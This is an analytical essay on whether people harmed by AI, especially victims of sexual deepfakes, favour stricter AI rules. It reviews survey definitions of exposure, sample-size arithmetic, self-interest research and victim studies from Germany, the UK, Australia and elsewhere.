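# How personal exposure to harm shapes who favours or resists AI restrictions

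## Who counts as exposed to harm from AI, and what counts as a restriction?

Research on public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) mostly reports national averages, such as the share of people who are worried about AI or favour regulating it. A smaller body of work examines how these attitudes differ between groups. AI does not harm everyone equally. Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic nude or sexual images of real people made with AI without their consent, harm the people depicted, while some of the people who make them do so for entertainment. Face recognition makes errors more often on darker-skinned women than on white men. Automation threatens some workers' jobs, while other workers earn their living by building it. Researchers ask whether people exposed to such harms want tighter limits on AI than everyone else does, and whether the harm itself is the reason.

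Suppose an interviewer asks two people in Germany whether apps that undress people in photographs should be banned worldwide. One has found a nude picture of herself online, which a former classmate made from her profile photo. The other edits pictures with AI tools every day, and nobody has ever misused his face. Both may well say yes, as 84% did in Bitkom's *KI-Entkleidungs-Apps* (2026), a survey of 1,006 people for the German digital industry association. But Bitkom published no separate figure for people whom such an app had undressed, so the results don't distinguish her answer from his.

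### Four ways to be exposed

Calling her "exposed" and him "not exposed" seems natural, yet researchers use the word for at least four conditions:

- direct victimisation: having been the target of a harm oneself, like the woman with the profile photo;
- group exposure: belonging to a group that a harm strikes more often, whether or not it has struck the person answering;
- perceived risk: how likely or how serious a person thinks a harm is, with or without experience of it;
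- encounter: having seen harmful AI content without being its target.

Someone who uses AI daily may well have encountered sexual deepfakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that these deepfakes overwhelmingly target women and girls, so a woman who has never seen one still has group exposure. They add that systematic data on the prevalence of such abuse remain limited.

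How many people count as exposed to harm depends on the measure. In Bitkom's sample, 53% had come across "something like this" within a year outside news coverage, 43% feared that someone would manipulate pictures of them, and 66% feared it for their children or people close to them. Even the 53% figure is vague, because it could include people who had seen an advert for an app or a picture in a group chat, or heard a colleague's anecdote. Perceived risk can also be measured in more than one way, since people can fear something that they do not expect. In a YouGov survey of German adults commissioned by the internet industry association eco, only 28% thought it likely that someone would create damaging or abusive AI content about them, according to eco's *Deepfakes* (2026), though the two surveys differ in other ways too.

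People's fear of online harm does not closely track their experience of it. Stevens, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*, asked UK adults where their fears came from. The most common answer was the media, given by 65% of women and 60% of men. About 30% of each named personal experience.

Different measures of exposure can produce opposite results, and each result can be correct for its own measure. In *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults and found that men were more likely to have seen deepfake pornography, while women were more likely to fear becoming its target. If women in such a sample also favour stricter rules, a researcher who defines exposure as having seen this material may find that exposed people are less supportive of limits, while one who defines it as fear of being targeted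 may find that they are more supportive.

Rates of direct victimisation depend heavily on what counts. In a ten-country survey in 2023, 2.2% of respondents reported being victims of sexual deepfake videos, including threats to share them. From the same survey, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports 22.6% for image-based sexual abuse in general, which includes real pictures that someone took, shared or threatened to share without consent. Bitkom's *Ein Viertel der Deutschen hat digitale Gewalt erlebt* (2026) gives 25% for "digital violence", which includes insulting messages and bullying. A statement that "victims" want tougher rules could refer to any of these groups, and the highest rate is more than ten times the lowest.

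### Four kinds of restriction

"Restriction" can also mean several things. A legislature can make it an offence for a user to create or share a sexual deepfake. It can place duties on firms, such as deleting reported images quickly, and fine those that fail. It can also ban a product. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, whether or not the law requires it.

Large majorities back several of these restrictions. In Bitkom's survey on digital violence, 80% of Germans wanted criminal penalties for creating or sharing intimate images without consent, and 81% wanted platforms to be required to check and delete reported abuse quickly. *Einschätzungen zur Kontrolle und Regulierung von KI-generierten Inhalten* (2026), a forsa poll for the campaign group Campact, found 92% in favour of tighter control and punishment of big technology companies that leave AI-manipulated content online.

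Total support for each measure cannot show whether people have a single, general preference for restriction. Sippy and colleagues let respondents choose as many measures as they liked. Of these respondents, 72.1% chose strict legislation against creating and distributing harmful deepfakes, and 71.8% chose bans on platforms that host them. Nearly the same people may have chosen both, but the totals are equally compatible with 28% wanting the law without the ban and another 28% wanting the reverse.

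People have good reasons to split in this way, because the measures burden different people. A daily user who makes no deepfakes loses nothing when a court punishes those who do. He may lose something if refusals are built into his image editor, because a cautious model may also reject a swimwear advert or a life-drawing study. A criminal law can help the woman in a deepfake only once the picture exists, and usually only if she reports it. Among the victims of image-based abuse whom Umbach and colleagues surveyed, 30.9% had told nobody. A victim might also care far more about fast removal than about prosecution, and Sippy and colleagues note that some targets would rather not pursue criminal proceedings.

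People can also support some restrictions and oppose others on principle. The German advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch (2026) wants the law to hold providers responsible when their tools clearly make it easier to produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes. It also warns against making providers liable for every possible use of a product, and against a ban so broad that it covers nude images of invented people or of people who consented. A survey with only one question about "stricter rules" could not record this position.

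People also disagree about who should be in charge. *How do people feel about AI?*, a late-2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 88% thought it important that government or regulators, and not just companies, have the power to stop a seriously harmful AI product. But when asked who should be most responsible for safe use, respondents aged 18 to 44 leaned towards the companies developing AI, while those over 55 leaned towards an independent regulator.

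Actual laws mix these kinds of restriction. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026, combines a product ban, fines and a demand for built-in refusals. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026), which relays reporting in WIRED, an app may stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, and fines for a breach can reach 35 million euros. Enforcement has barely begun. The researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten most popular sites from at least two EU countries, and eight of the ten removed clothing from a computer-generated test image of a woman. Someone who tells a pollster that bans are pointless may be thinking of results like these and may have no objection to banning the apps.

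### How a question about harm can mislead

The Ada Lovelace and Turing survey also shows how easily a measure of exposure to AI harm can include cases that didn't involve AI. The researchers asked how often people had encountered four online harms that "may have been AI-generated": false information, deepfakes, fraud, and material that encourages hatred, abuse or violence. In the UK, 67% of the public reported encountering at least one of them a few times or more, and 39% many times. For each harm, at least a fifth of people were unsure whether AI had played any part.

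Respondents can't always tell whether AI was involved, so the count can be too high or too low. Some will have blamed AI for an ordinary scam email, and others will have taken a good deepfake for real and not reported it. The larger problem is that the question groups people who were targeted with people who only saw the content. A pensioner who lost her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice and a student who laughed at a fake video of a politician can both truthfully report having encountered a harm.

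How many people count as exposed depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 58% had encountered fraud or scams that may have involved AI. Five months earlier, Sippy and colleagues asked a UK sample about fraudulent deepfakes that impersonate someone the respondent knows, and 9% had encountered one. The samples came from different panels, but the difference in questions almost certainly explains most of the gap.

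The qualification "may have been" also tends to be dropped. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, refers to "AI-related harm" without it, and reports the 67% alongside the 72% who said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Both figures describe the whole public, so they don't show whether the people who encountered harm are the ones who want the laws.

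People also misremember what they have seen. Sippy and colleagues included invented political deepfakes in a list of real ones. On average, 9.1% of respondents said they remembered seeing each real deepfake, and 3.5% said they remembered seeing each invented one. This suggests that more than a third of the apparent recall was mistaken.

Men reported encountering all four harms more than women did in the Ada Lovelace survey. If encountering a harm meant being a victim of it, men would be the more exposed sex. The researchers suggest that the gap may instead arise because women, who are more afraid of becoming targets, limit what they post and whom they deal with online, but they say they lack the data to test this.

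Stevens and colleagues surveyed 1,992 UK adults in June 2023. Fear of online harm made people less likely to share opinions, according to 59% of women and 41% of men when asked about its effect on them, and less likely to share photos, according to 54% of women and 40% of men. Among women, 89% had made an account private, compared with 81% of men, and 23% felt comfortable expressing political views online, compared with 40% of men.

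Women do hold back, but it is much less clear whether that explains the encounter gap. Stevens and colleagues also found that men and women use the internet and social media about equally. Women hold back from speaking, and a person who posts nothing still scrolls past false news and deepfakes. Men may also spend more time where such material circulates, or be quicker to label what they see as AI. Holding back should protect better against becoming a target, since stalkers and abusers need someone to reach, but the evidence for this is mixed. Women reported more cyberstalking and unsolicited sexual images than men did, despite taking more precautions, while men reported more trolling and threats of physical violence. Because all the answers were collected at one point in time, it is also impossible to tell from them whether fear leads to caution or bad experiences lead to both.

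### Why surveys rarely hold enough victims

The obvious remedy is to find people whom AI has directly harmed and ask what they want. Arithmetic gets in the way. If 2.2% of people have been targets of a sexual deepfake, a survey of 1,000 contains about 22 of them. The usual margin of error for a percentage p in a random sample of n people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which is widest when opinion splits evenly. With p at 0.5 and n at 22, it comes to about 21 percentage points either way. If half of those 22 victims backed a measure, the true share among all victims could plausibly lie anywhere from 29% to 71%. A survey of 16,000 would hold about 352 victims, and the margin would shrink to about 5 points. Spread over ten countries, though, that is some 35 victims in each, and the margin within a country is back to around 17.

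High general support makes it even harder to detect a difference between victims and the public. When 84% of the public already wants a ban, support among victims can be at most 16 points higher. The margin of error for 22 people at that level of support is about 15 points, so only near-unanimous support among victims would stand out as higher.

Mistaken answers also distort results more when the group of victims is small. If one in every hundred people who were never targets wrongly report being victims, a survey of 1,000 people would count about ten false victims along with 22 real ones. Recruiting through helplines or the police would find more real victims, but it would miss all those who never told anyone.

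Most researchers therefore fall back on group exposure and compare women with men, or ethnic minorities with the majority. Women make up about half of any sample, and the 1,875 women in the Ada Lovelace survey give a margin of error of just over 2 points. It is harder to recruit enough people from ethnic minorities. The institute wanted at least 380 Black respondents but found only 353 Black people on the entire panel, invited them all and got 198 respondents.

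Using gender as a proxy for personal harm can be misleading. Suppose, generously, that 3% of women and 1% of men have been targets, and that being a target raises support for a ban by 30 percentage points. This would raise overall support by 0.9 points among women and 0.3 among men, creating a gender gap of 0.6 points. If a survey finds a gap of ten points, nearly all of it must come from people who have never been targets. Their fear, their politics or their friends' experiences may explain it, but comparing women with men cannot separate these explanations.

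Researchers who use gender as a proxy for exposure may even treat the less exposed group as the exposed one. Umbach and colleagues found the same overall rate of image-based abuse among men and women, though women reported greater harm from it. Rates were higher among LGBTQ+ people of both sexes. They also cite earlier work in which more men than women said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. Those men count as unexposed in a comparison by gender.

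## Does being harmed change what people want from policy?

Research on older policy questions has found that a person's own stake in an issue is often a poor guide to their opinion on it. So even if a survey did reach enough victims of AI harm, and they wanted stricter rules than everyone else, there would be some reason to doubt that the harm had changed their minds.

### What counts as self-interest

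Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, compared the effects of short-term self-interest and "symbolic attitudes" on American voters in 1976. Symbolic attitudes are long-held loyalties such as party identification and liberal or conservative ideology. The policy issues were unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing, the practice of taking children to schools outside their neighbourhood to end racial segregation. Self-interest had very little effect on people's policy preferences or votes, while symbolic attitudes had much more. American surveys spanning 30 years show the same pattern, and self-interest matters no more among people who know a lot about politics than among those who know less.

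David Sears and Carolyn Funk reached a similar verdict when they reviewed such research in 1991. They counted something as self-interest only if it affected the material well-being of a person or their immediate family in the short to medium term. This definition includes losing a job but excludes humiliation and harm to people like oneself. On a strict reading, a woman whose former classmate has made a nude picture of her has little self-interest in a ban on undressing apps, unless the picture costs her money or work.

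Chong, Citrin and Conley (2001), in *When Self-Interest Matters*, similarly defined self-interest as "the tangible, relatively immediate, personal or family benefits of a policy". They surveyed a random sample of Americans by telephone on issues such as Social Security reform and tax relief on mortgages. People followed their own interest more when they had a clear stake, or when the interviewer had prompted them to think about it. With less at stake, or after a prompt about society as a whole, they relied more on their values. This may matter for AI, where stakes are often unclear. A homeowner knows roughly what he would lose if mortgage relief ended, but few people could say what they would gain if AI firms had to publish risk assessments.

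Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban argued in 2017 that narrow definitions had made self-interest look weaker than it is. They find large effects even under the usual definition. In ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*, they report that over half of the unemployed want more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with around a quarter of people who work full time. They also reject the assumption that a group's interest is separate from its members' interests. In their view, a woman who supports a policy that would help women may simply be supporting what is good for her.

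The gap over unemployment benefits is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that losing a job changes anyone's opinion. People in insecure work may have favoured generous benefits all along, in which case the gap reflects who becomes unemployed (a selection effect). The wider definition of self-interest is also hard to test. If whatever a group favours counts as its members' interest, hardly any survey result could show that self-interest doesn't matter. If women wanted stricter rules on sexual deepfakes than men did, Weeden and Kurzban could read the gap as self-interest, while Sears and Funk would first ask which women stood to gain something tangible.

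A personal stake might also matter without changing anyone's position. The psychologist William Crano argued that it makes people's attitudes more consistent with one another and with their behaviour, citing data on white Americans' opposition to busing. In *The impact of self-interest on attitudes*, Sears (1997) replied that the findings were not very strong. If Crano is right, a poll could show equal support for a ban among victims and everyone else, even if the victims who support it are more likely to write to their representatives.

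Timing may also matter. *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* predicts that people give more weight to material self-interest when judging something in the near future, and more to values when it is far off. A survey about an AI law due next month might therefore find more self-interest than one about how society should govern AI in 2040.

### Crime victims in Latin America and the United States

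Crime is a closer comparison for AI harm than mortgages are, because its victims often suffer fear and a loss of control as well as financial loss. The two main pieces of evidence conflict.

In *Policy Preferences after Crime Victimization*, Visconti (2019) followed Brazilians over time and analysed surveys from 18 Latin American countries. Crime victims were more likely than others to support "iron-fist" measures, such as letting the state use repression against crime. They also valued democracy less, which Visconti thinks might explain why they would accept the erosion of basic rights. However, other evidence from Brazil suggests that people can tolerate unlawful policing without giving up their broader commitment to democracy.

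In *Does crime cause punitiveness?*, Kleck and Jackson (2017) analysed US national survey data on support for the death penalty and for longer prison sentences for four crimes. They found no significant positive link between this support and having been a victim, knowing a victim, living in a high-crime area, thinking oneself at risk or fearing crime. Support for harsh punishment was instead associated with watching local television news, the Republican share of a person's county, and race.

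One possible reason for the disagreement is the design of the studies. A single survey compares victims with other people, who may have differed from them before any crime took place. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, allows a researcher to compare changes:

effect = (change among new victims) − (change among everyone else).

Suppose that support for harsh policing rises from 40% to 50% among people who become victims, and from 50% to 52% among everyone else. A single survey at the end would find victims less punitive, at 50% against 52%. A panel that tracked both groups would show that crime had raised victims' support by 8 points, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If American victims come disproportionately from groups that distrust the police, Kleck and Jackson's data could obscure a similar effect.

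But single surveys often overstate the effects of victimisation. In research on fear of crime, they show larger effects than panels do. Visconti's surveys from 18 countries also compare different people, and their results agree with those of his Brazilian panel. Study design therefore probably explains less of the disagreement between studies than the questions and the setting do.

The two studies asked about different things. A woman who has just been robbed may want soldiers patrolling her street but care little whether robbers serve five years or eight. The setting could also matter. Several Latin American countries have murder rates many times the American one, and their courts leave many killings unsolved, so a victim there may see force as the only protection available. The United States already has long prison sentences, and its arguments about crime have been tied to race for decades.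 According to *Moral Foundations, Intuitions of Justice, and the Intricacies of Punitive Sentiment*, racial resentment is one of the most consistent predictors of support for harsh punishment there, while the evidence that concern about crime explains this support is mixed.

The evidence is mixed, and American studies disagree even about whether people who fear crime are more punitive. *Punitive attitudes toward criminals*, based on interviews with 2,250 Floridians, found that people who feared crime supported harsh punishment more, across racial and ethnic groups. Public demand for punishment in the United States and in England and Wales has tended to follow crime rates over time. But people can react to crime in their country without being victims, so this pattern does not prove that victims become harsher.

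### Expecting harm from AI

Research on AI policy has mostly measured what people expect to happen to them, and much less often what has already happened. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

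- its purpose, either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation;
- who would develop it, either government authorities or technology firms;
- its level, either national or international.

Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

Proposals meant to strengthen safety were about 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals meant to strengthen innovation. Government authorship and an international scope each added about 3 points. The 12-point figure actually understates how people chose when safety and innovation competed. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. If p is the share who chose safety in the remaining 57%, then

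0.57 × (2p − 1) ≈ 0.125,

which makes p about 0.61. When people had to pick one or the other, roughly 61% picked safety and 39% picked innovation.

The safety advantage varied widely between countries. It was 22 points in the UK, 21 in Germany, 17 in the US, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil. In India it was 3 points and in China about 1, and neither figure was statistically significant in the main analysis. The advantage was also 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these.

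Support for regulation in general averaged 5.28 on a 1-to-7 scale and didn't differ significantly between men and women or between broad occupational groups. However, job titles only roughly indicate who might lose work to AI.

The finding most relevant to exposure is that people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg describe these people as seeing AI as "personally consequential" in their summary of the results, and later refer to "personal exposure". The appendix shows that the comparison was narrower than these phrases, which could suggest that anyone whose life AI will change a great deal wants more safety.

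Before each set of choices, the researchers asked respondents how much AI in that area would affect them. They then asked those who expected at least some effect whether it would be mainly positive or negative. The comparison uses the second question to compare people who expected mostly bad effects with people who expected mostly good ones, leaving out those who expected an even mixture. A translator who fears losing her clients and a programmer who expects a promotion might both say that AI will affect them "very much", but they would be in opposite groups.

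So the measure does separate good effects from bad, and it captures perceived risk. People who expected AI to harm them preferred safety more strongly in all three areas, but the researchers didn't ask whether AI had already harmed them. The experiment also can't establish that their expectations caused the preference. The researchers randomised the features of the proposals, so they can say that a safety purpose wins support, but they couldn't randomise who was pessimistic. Someone who thinks AI is bad for society may also expect it to be bad for her, but favour safety only because of its effects on society.

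The choices also provide little evidence about support for particular restrictions. Both options in every pair were forms of regulation, and a person who preferred "safety" might have had a ban, fines or better testing in mind.

### Reading about harm and seeing it happen to others

Researchers can give people information about a harm in an experiment, but they can't make them victims of it. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, divided 1,985 American adults into four groups in June 2024. One group read about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, for example by impersonating politicians. Two others read about campaigns that used it for internal work or to reach voters, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked everyone whether they supported an immediate, temporary ban on developing or using powerful AI.

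In the control group, 29% agreed, compared with 38% of people who had read about deception. With about 497 people in each group, the margin of error on this nine-point difference is roughly 6 points, so the effect could be small or fairly large but is unlikely to be zero. Reading the same text also made people feel less in control of their lives.

Narrow self-interest doesn't explain this well, because the readers had lost nothing and a halt to all powerful AI goes far beyond what it would take to stop fake campaign videos. Party loyalty doesn't explain it well either. In a further experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, Jungherr and colleagues attributed the deception to one party or the other. Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party they read about. Democrats and Republicans both disapproved of their own party's deceptive use of AI, but neither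 group rated its party lower for it. Some people seem to have blamed the technology rather than the politicians.

The texts were short, and Jungherr and colleagues think repeated exposure to vivid material might have a stronger effect. The effect of one text may also fade within days.

Seeing abuse doesn't always lead people to want it removed. In 2022, political scientists showed 5,130 American adults a social media post and asked whether the platform should leave it alone, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account. The post was about LGBTQ people, billionaires or the driver of a pickup truck with Christian bumper stickers. Some versions merely disagreed with the target, while others were rude, intolerant or threatening. None of the posts involved AI.

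Compared with civil disagreement, rudeness and intolerance each raised support for some kind of action by about 19 percentage points, and a threat of violence raised it by 42. These effects are much larger than the nine points in the election experiment. Demand for action was still limited because it started low and many people chose mild measures. Only about 11% wanted to remove a rude or intolerant post about LGBTQ people. Even when the post threatened to punch them in the face, only about half wanted to remove it or suspend its author, compared with about 14% when the same threat was made against the Christian driver.

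The target of an attack affected people's responses. But when the researchers showed another 3,734 people attacks on Democrats or Republicans, neither party's supporters demanded significantly more action if the victim was one of their own. Concern for free speech may explain some of the reluctance to demand action. Removing a post silences an identifiable person, whereas halting AI development can seem to harm only companies.

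The respondents in these experiments were bystanders, who may support rules because they think harmful content influences other people more than themselves (the third-person effect). Targets have other reasons for their views, and not all of these lead them to support restriction. People who often encounter abuse may come to see it as normal. Some online gamers, for example, don't report insults because they regard them as part of the game. Among such people, those exposed to more abuse could be less likely to want rules.

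### Four routes from harm to opinion

If the woman who found a nude picture of herself online now favours stricter rules, one possible reason is self-interest, since she wants the picture gone and a law could help. She may also have come to think that such abuse is more common than she had supposed, which would raise her perceived risk. A third possibility is solidarity with other women. Or she may have learned how the system fails, perhaps because the app never checked whose photograph it was and the platform's reporting form produced only an automatic reply.

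Each of these routes should leave a different trace:

| Route | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Victims favour measures that would still help them, and care less about measures that come too late for them or carry a personal cost |
| Heightened perceived risk | Support rises mainly among victims who now see more danger, and falls if they learn that the danger is smaller than they feared |
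| Solidarity | Support rises among other members of the group after an attack on one of them, even among members who feel safe themselves |
| Learning how a system fails | Victims turn to measures that would fix the failure they met, and helpline staff who see the same failure at work agree with them |

The results of the election experiments are more consistent with heightened perceived risk than with solidarity, since Democrats reacted to deception by either party and readers of the deception text felt less in control. But those readers may also have learned something new about what AI can do, and the experiments can't separate that effect from fear. In the toxic-speech experiments, shared party membership made little difference, which is evidence against solidarity between fellow partisans but reveals little about people who share a more personal vulnerability, such as women who have all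 had to make their accounts private.

A questionnaire that asks about both fear and policy can't show whether fear leads people to want a ban, because people who already want one may rate the danger higher to justify it. Researchers could instead randomly assign respondents to read either accurate figures on the risk or an account of how long a platform took to delete a reported picture. If the figures change opinions on policy and the account doesn't, perceived risk is the more likely explanation for how harm changes policy views.

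Such experiments still cannot show how being harmed directly changes people's policy views. To study that, researchers would need to survey a panel like Visconti's about several kinds of restriction before anyone is harmed. The panel would have to be large, because if one person in 200 became the target of a sexual deepfake between two rounds of questions, a panel of 20,000 would include only about 100 new victims.

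## Do people targeted by sexual deepfakes want stricter rules?

No known study has compared the policy views of sexual deepfake victims with those of people who have not been targeted. This comparison should be easier to make for sexual deepfakes than for other AI harms, because the harm falls on an identifiable person, several surveys have measured how many people are affected, and at least one of those surveys also included questions about what should be a crime. The existing evidence covers how victims react to the abuse, and the views of women, people who fear being depicted, and people who have only seen deepfakes.

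### How many people have been targeted

The ten-country survey that produced the 2.2% figure used a narrow definition. YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in May and June 2023. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) report in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* that 1.2% said someone had made a sexual deepfake video of them, 1.3% said someone had posted or sent one, and 1.2% said someone had threatened to. Some people reported more than one of these. In the same survey, 1.8% admitted having made, shared or threatened to share such a video of somebody else.

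To reach these figures, the researchers asked about digitally altered sexual images, then whether the image was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. They left out anyone who wasn't sure. If the woman with the altered profile photo had lived in one of the ten countries, she would have been excluded at the second question because her picture was a still.

Wider definitions give higher figures. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues cite their earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, in which over 14% said someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered nude or sexual image of them. That survey came out in 2022, before AI image generators were common, and the question also covered ordinary photo editing, so much of the 14% probably has nothing to do with AI.

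A more recent British figure, about 6%, lies in between. The research firm Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025, and *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) presented the main results that November. In a submission to the communications regulator Ofcom, the firm gave percentages for what self-reported victims of sexual deepfakes did next, and these imply about 102 victims in the sample. Undressing apps had spread since 2023, so some of the increase may be real, but the firm warns against generalising from this survey to the wider population.

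Another 6% figure comes from Ofcom research relayed by SWGfL, a British online safety charity. Among adults who had seen any synthetic content, 14% had seen sexual deepfakes, and 6% of those said the deepfake showed themselves. That is about 0.8% of adults who had seen synthetic content, a smaller group than all adults. Quoting the 6% as the share of British adults depicted would therefore overstate it by a factor of at least seven.

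Surveys of young people can group victims with friends of victims. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) is a national Australian study of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18. Australian politician Kate Chaney reports in *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), on her website, that at least one in 25 had either experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18 or had a close friend who had. If each teenager was answering for themselves and four friends, and the cases were unrelated, a rate of under 1% per person would produce that result.

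All these figures also miss victims who don't know they are victims. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague for his own use has no reason to tell her. Umbach and colleagues expect victims to be unaware more often with deepfakes than with real images, because the maker needs only a photograph of the victim that is already online.

### Why men report at least as much abuse as women

In the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that someone had made a sexual deepfake video of them. The figures were 1.6% and 0.8% for threats, and 1.5% and 1.0% for sharing, though the difference for sharing could be due to chance. These results seem to contradict a 2019 count of online deepfake videos, cited by Crest Advisory, which found that 96% were sexual and depicted women.

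Both findings can be right because they count different things. Many of the videos show actresses and singers, who are unlikely to be on a YouGov panel. One famous woman may appear in hundreds of videos and still count as one victim. A blackmailer may never post the image, so the victim appears in a survey but not in a count of what is online.

Blackmail does seem to affect men more often. Nicola Henry, one of the researchers on the ten-country survey, told The New Daily (2024) that 18.8% of Australian men and 13.1% of women had experienced sextortion as adults. Sextortion means threatening to share someone's intimate images unless they pay or do as they are told, and most of it needs no AI. But four of the 15 victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed described sextortion with deepfakes. One man refused to undress on a video call with somebody he had met online. The caller then turned a shirtless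 photo from the man's Facebook page into a nude, demanded money and, when he refused to pay, sent the picture to one of his friends.

Other men are targeted as a joke. One perpetrator told Flynn and colleagues that he had made sexual images of his friends for their stag parties. Umbach's team ran a newer survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that respondents who had shared sexual deepfakes more often said the images were of men (56%) than of women (41%). Only 3.2% of respondents had made, shared or threatened to share one, so these percentages are based on fairly few people.

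Known cases may overstate men's share of victims because people targeted for blackmail or as a joke are more likely to find out about the image. A blackmailer has to tell his victim about it, and a joker usually wants his friend to see it, but someone who makes a picture of a woman for sexual gratification can keep it secret. If women are more often the targets of these secret images, surveys will undercount women more than they undercount men. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

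Even if as many men as women were targeted, the harm wouldn't necessarily be equal. In an experiment by Eaton (2025), 1,925 adults in the US, the UK and Australia each saw a computer-generated nude of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man, presented as the victim of a sexual deepfake. Participants judged the women to be more harmed than the men. These were onlookers' judgments, but they may affect how willing a man is to call himself a victim, or whether he thinks a law was written for him.

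### The missing comparison

Umbach and colleagues have most of the data needed to compare the views of victims and others. They asked all their respondents whether making, sharing, viewing or paying for sexual deepfakes should be a crime, on a scale from −2 ("definitely should not") to 2 ("definitely should"). They also recorded who had been a victim. Their paper compares the answers by country and by gender. Women scored between 0.37 and 0.58 points higher than men on the deepfake items.

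At 2.2%, the sample holds about 367 victims. The published effect sizes suggest that answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the margin of error on the victims' average would be

1.96 × 1.4 / √367 ≈ 0.14 points,

or somewhat more after weighting. A gap between victims and non-victims half as large as the gap between women and men would probably show up. The victims come from ten countries with different laws, and the analysis would still be a snapshot that couldn't show whether the abuse had changed anyone's mind. But it would at least establish whether victims and non-victims differ.

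The gender figures can't show whether victims are more lenient, and no one has yet run the analysis that could test this. Men reported more victimisation and less support for criminal penalties than women, but there are far too few victims to produce the gender gap in support.

The survey's open question asked for any thoughts on deepfakes. None of the 1,296 people who wrote something relevant described having been a victim, so their answers don't show whether victims want stricter rules. Just over a quarter of the comments called for punishment, regulation or justice, and men were slightly more likely than women to write these. Women were more likely to condemn the practice itself, which they did in 48% of their comments, compared with 38% of men's. Even the gender difference therefore depends on whether people answer on a scale or in their own words.

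Research on image-based abuse in general comes a little closer to answering this question. *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse* (Powell, Scott and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from the same 6,109 people who produced the 14% estimate. Of these, 37.7% (2,306 people) had experienced some form of image-based abuse since the age of 16. Attitudes to such abuse were among the factors associated with having experienced it. But these attitudes don't tell us what policies people want, since someone may think that sharing a nude is a serious wrong and still not want the police involved.

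### What victims do, and what they may want

Without a survey of victims' preferences, the next best evidence is what victims do. Of the roughly 102 victims in Crest Advisory's sample, 61% had contacted the platform where the deepfake appeared, 60% a helpline or support service, and 51% the police. Victims averaged about 1.7 of these contacts, so many had tried more than one route. In a group of this size, the differences are too small to show that victims want removal and support more than prosecution.

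Crest Advisory's figures also conflict with helpline data. Turner reports in *One in Four See No Issue with Sexual Deepfakes, Police Survey Finds* that only 4% of people who reported abuse to Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline had also gone to the police. In Crest Advisory's group of about 102 victims, 62 contacted a helpline or support service and 52 contacted the police, so at least 12 must have done both, or 19% of those who sought support.

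Differences between the two groups might explain this conflict. The helpline also deals with real images, and Crest Advisory asked about any support service. But part of the conflict may come from careless answers, since a respondent who ticks "yes" to everything is counted as a victim who contacted the platform, the helpline and the police.

Whether someone reports a deepfake to the police is also a poor guide to what they want from the law. One woman may report it because she thinks the police can get the picture taken down, while another may not because she can't face having it shown in court. To address the second problem, police in Britain are exploring having investigators work from a description of the image so that fewer people have to see it. Crest Advisory notes that investigators sometimes need the material to stay online as evidence, so a victim may have to choose between quick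 removal and a stronger case. If pollsters asked her about each measure separately, she might support both, and they wouldn't learn which mattered more to her.

Interviews by Flynn and colleagues show that much may depend on the kind of abuse. In June 2024 the team interviewed 15 adult victims in Australia, 11 women and four men, as well as ten perpetrators. A recruitment company invited people from its database, and participants received a small payment. Recruiting this way avoided relying on campaigners or people who had already sought help, but the sample is still small and limited to people willing to talk to researchers about sexual abuse.

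One woman's former partner put her head on pornographic pictures as she was leaving him, to humiliate her in front of her family. She saw this as part of his abuse. Another learned from a stranger's email that somebody had uploaded an image of her to a website, and she still doesn't know who sent the email. A third was at work when friends told her that someone had opened an account in her name with a link to fake nudes.

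Criminal law might help the first woman, who knows who did it. The second has nobody to accuse, so removal may help her more. An Australian offence may do very little for the man on the video call, whose blackmailer could be in any country. These are guesses. The interviewers asked whether victims had sought support or reported the abuse, but the published analysis covers the forms the abuse took and the motives behind it. The paper's call to regulate deepfake tools, searches for them and advertisements, in addition to using criminal law, is the researchers' own recommendation.

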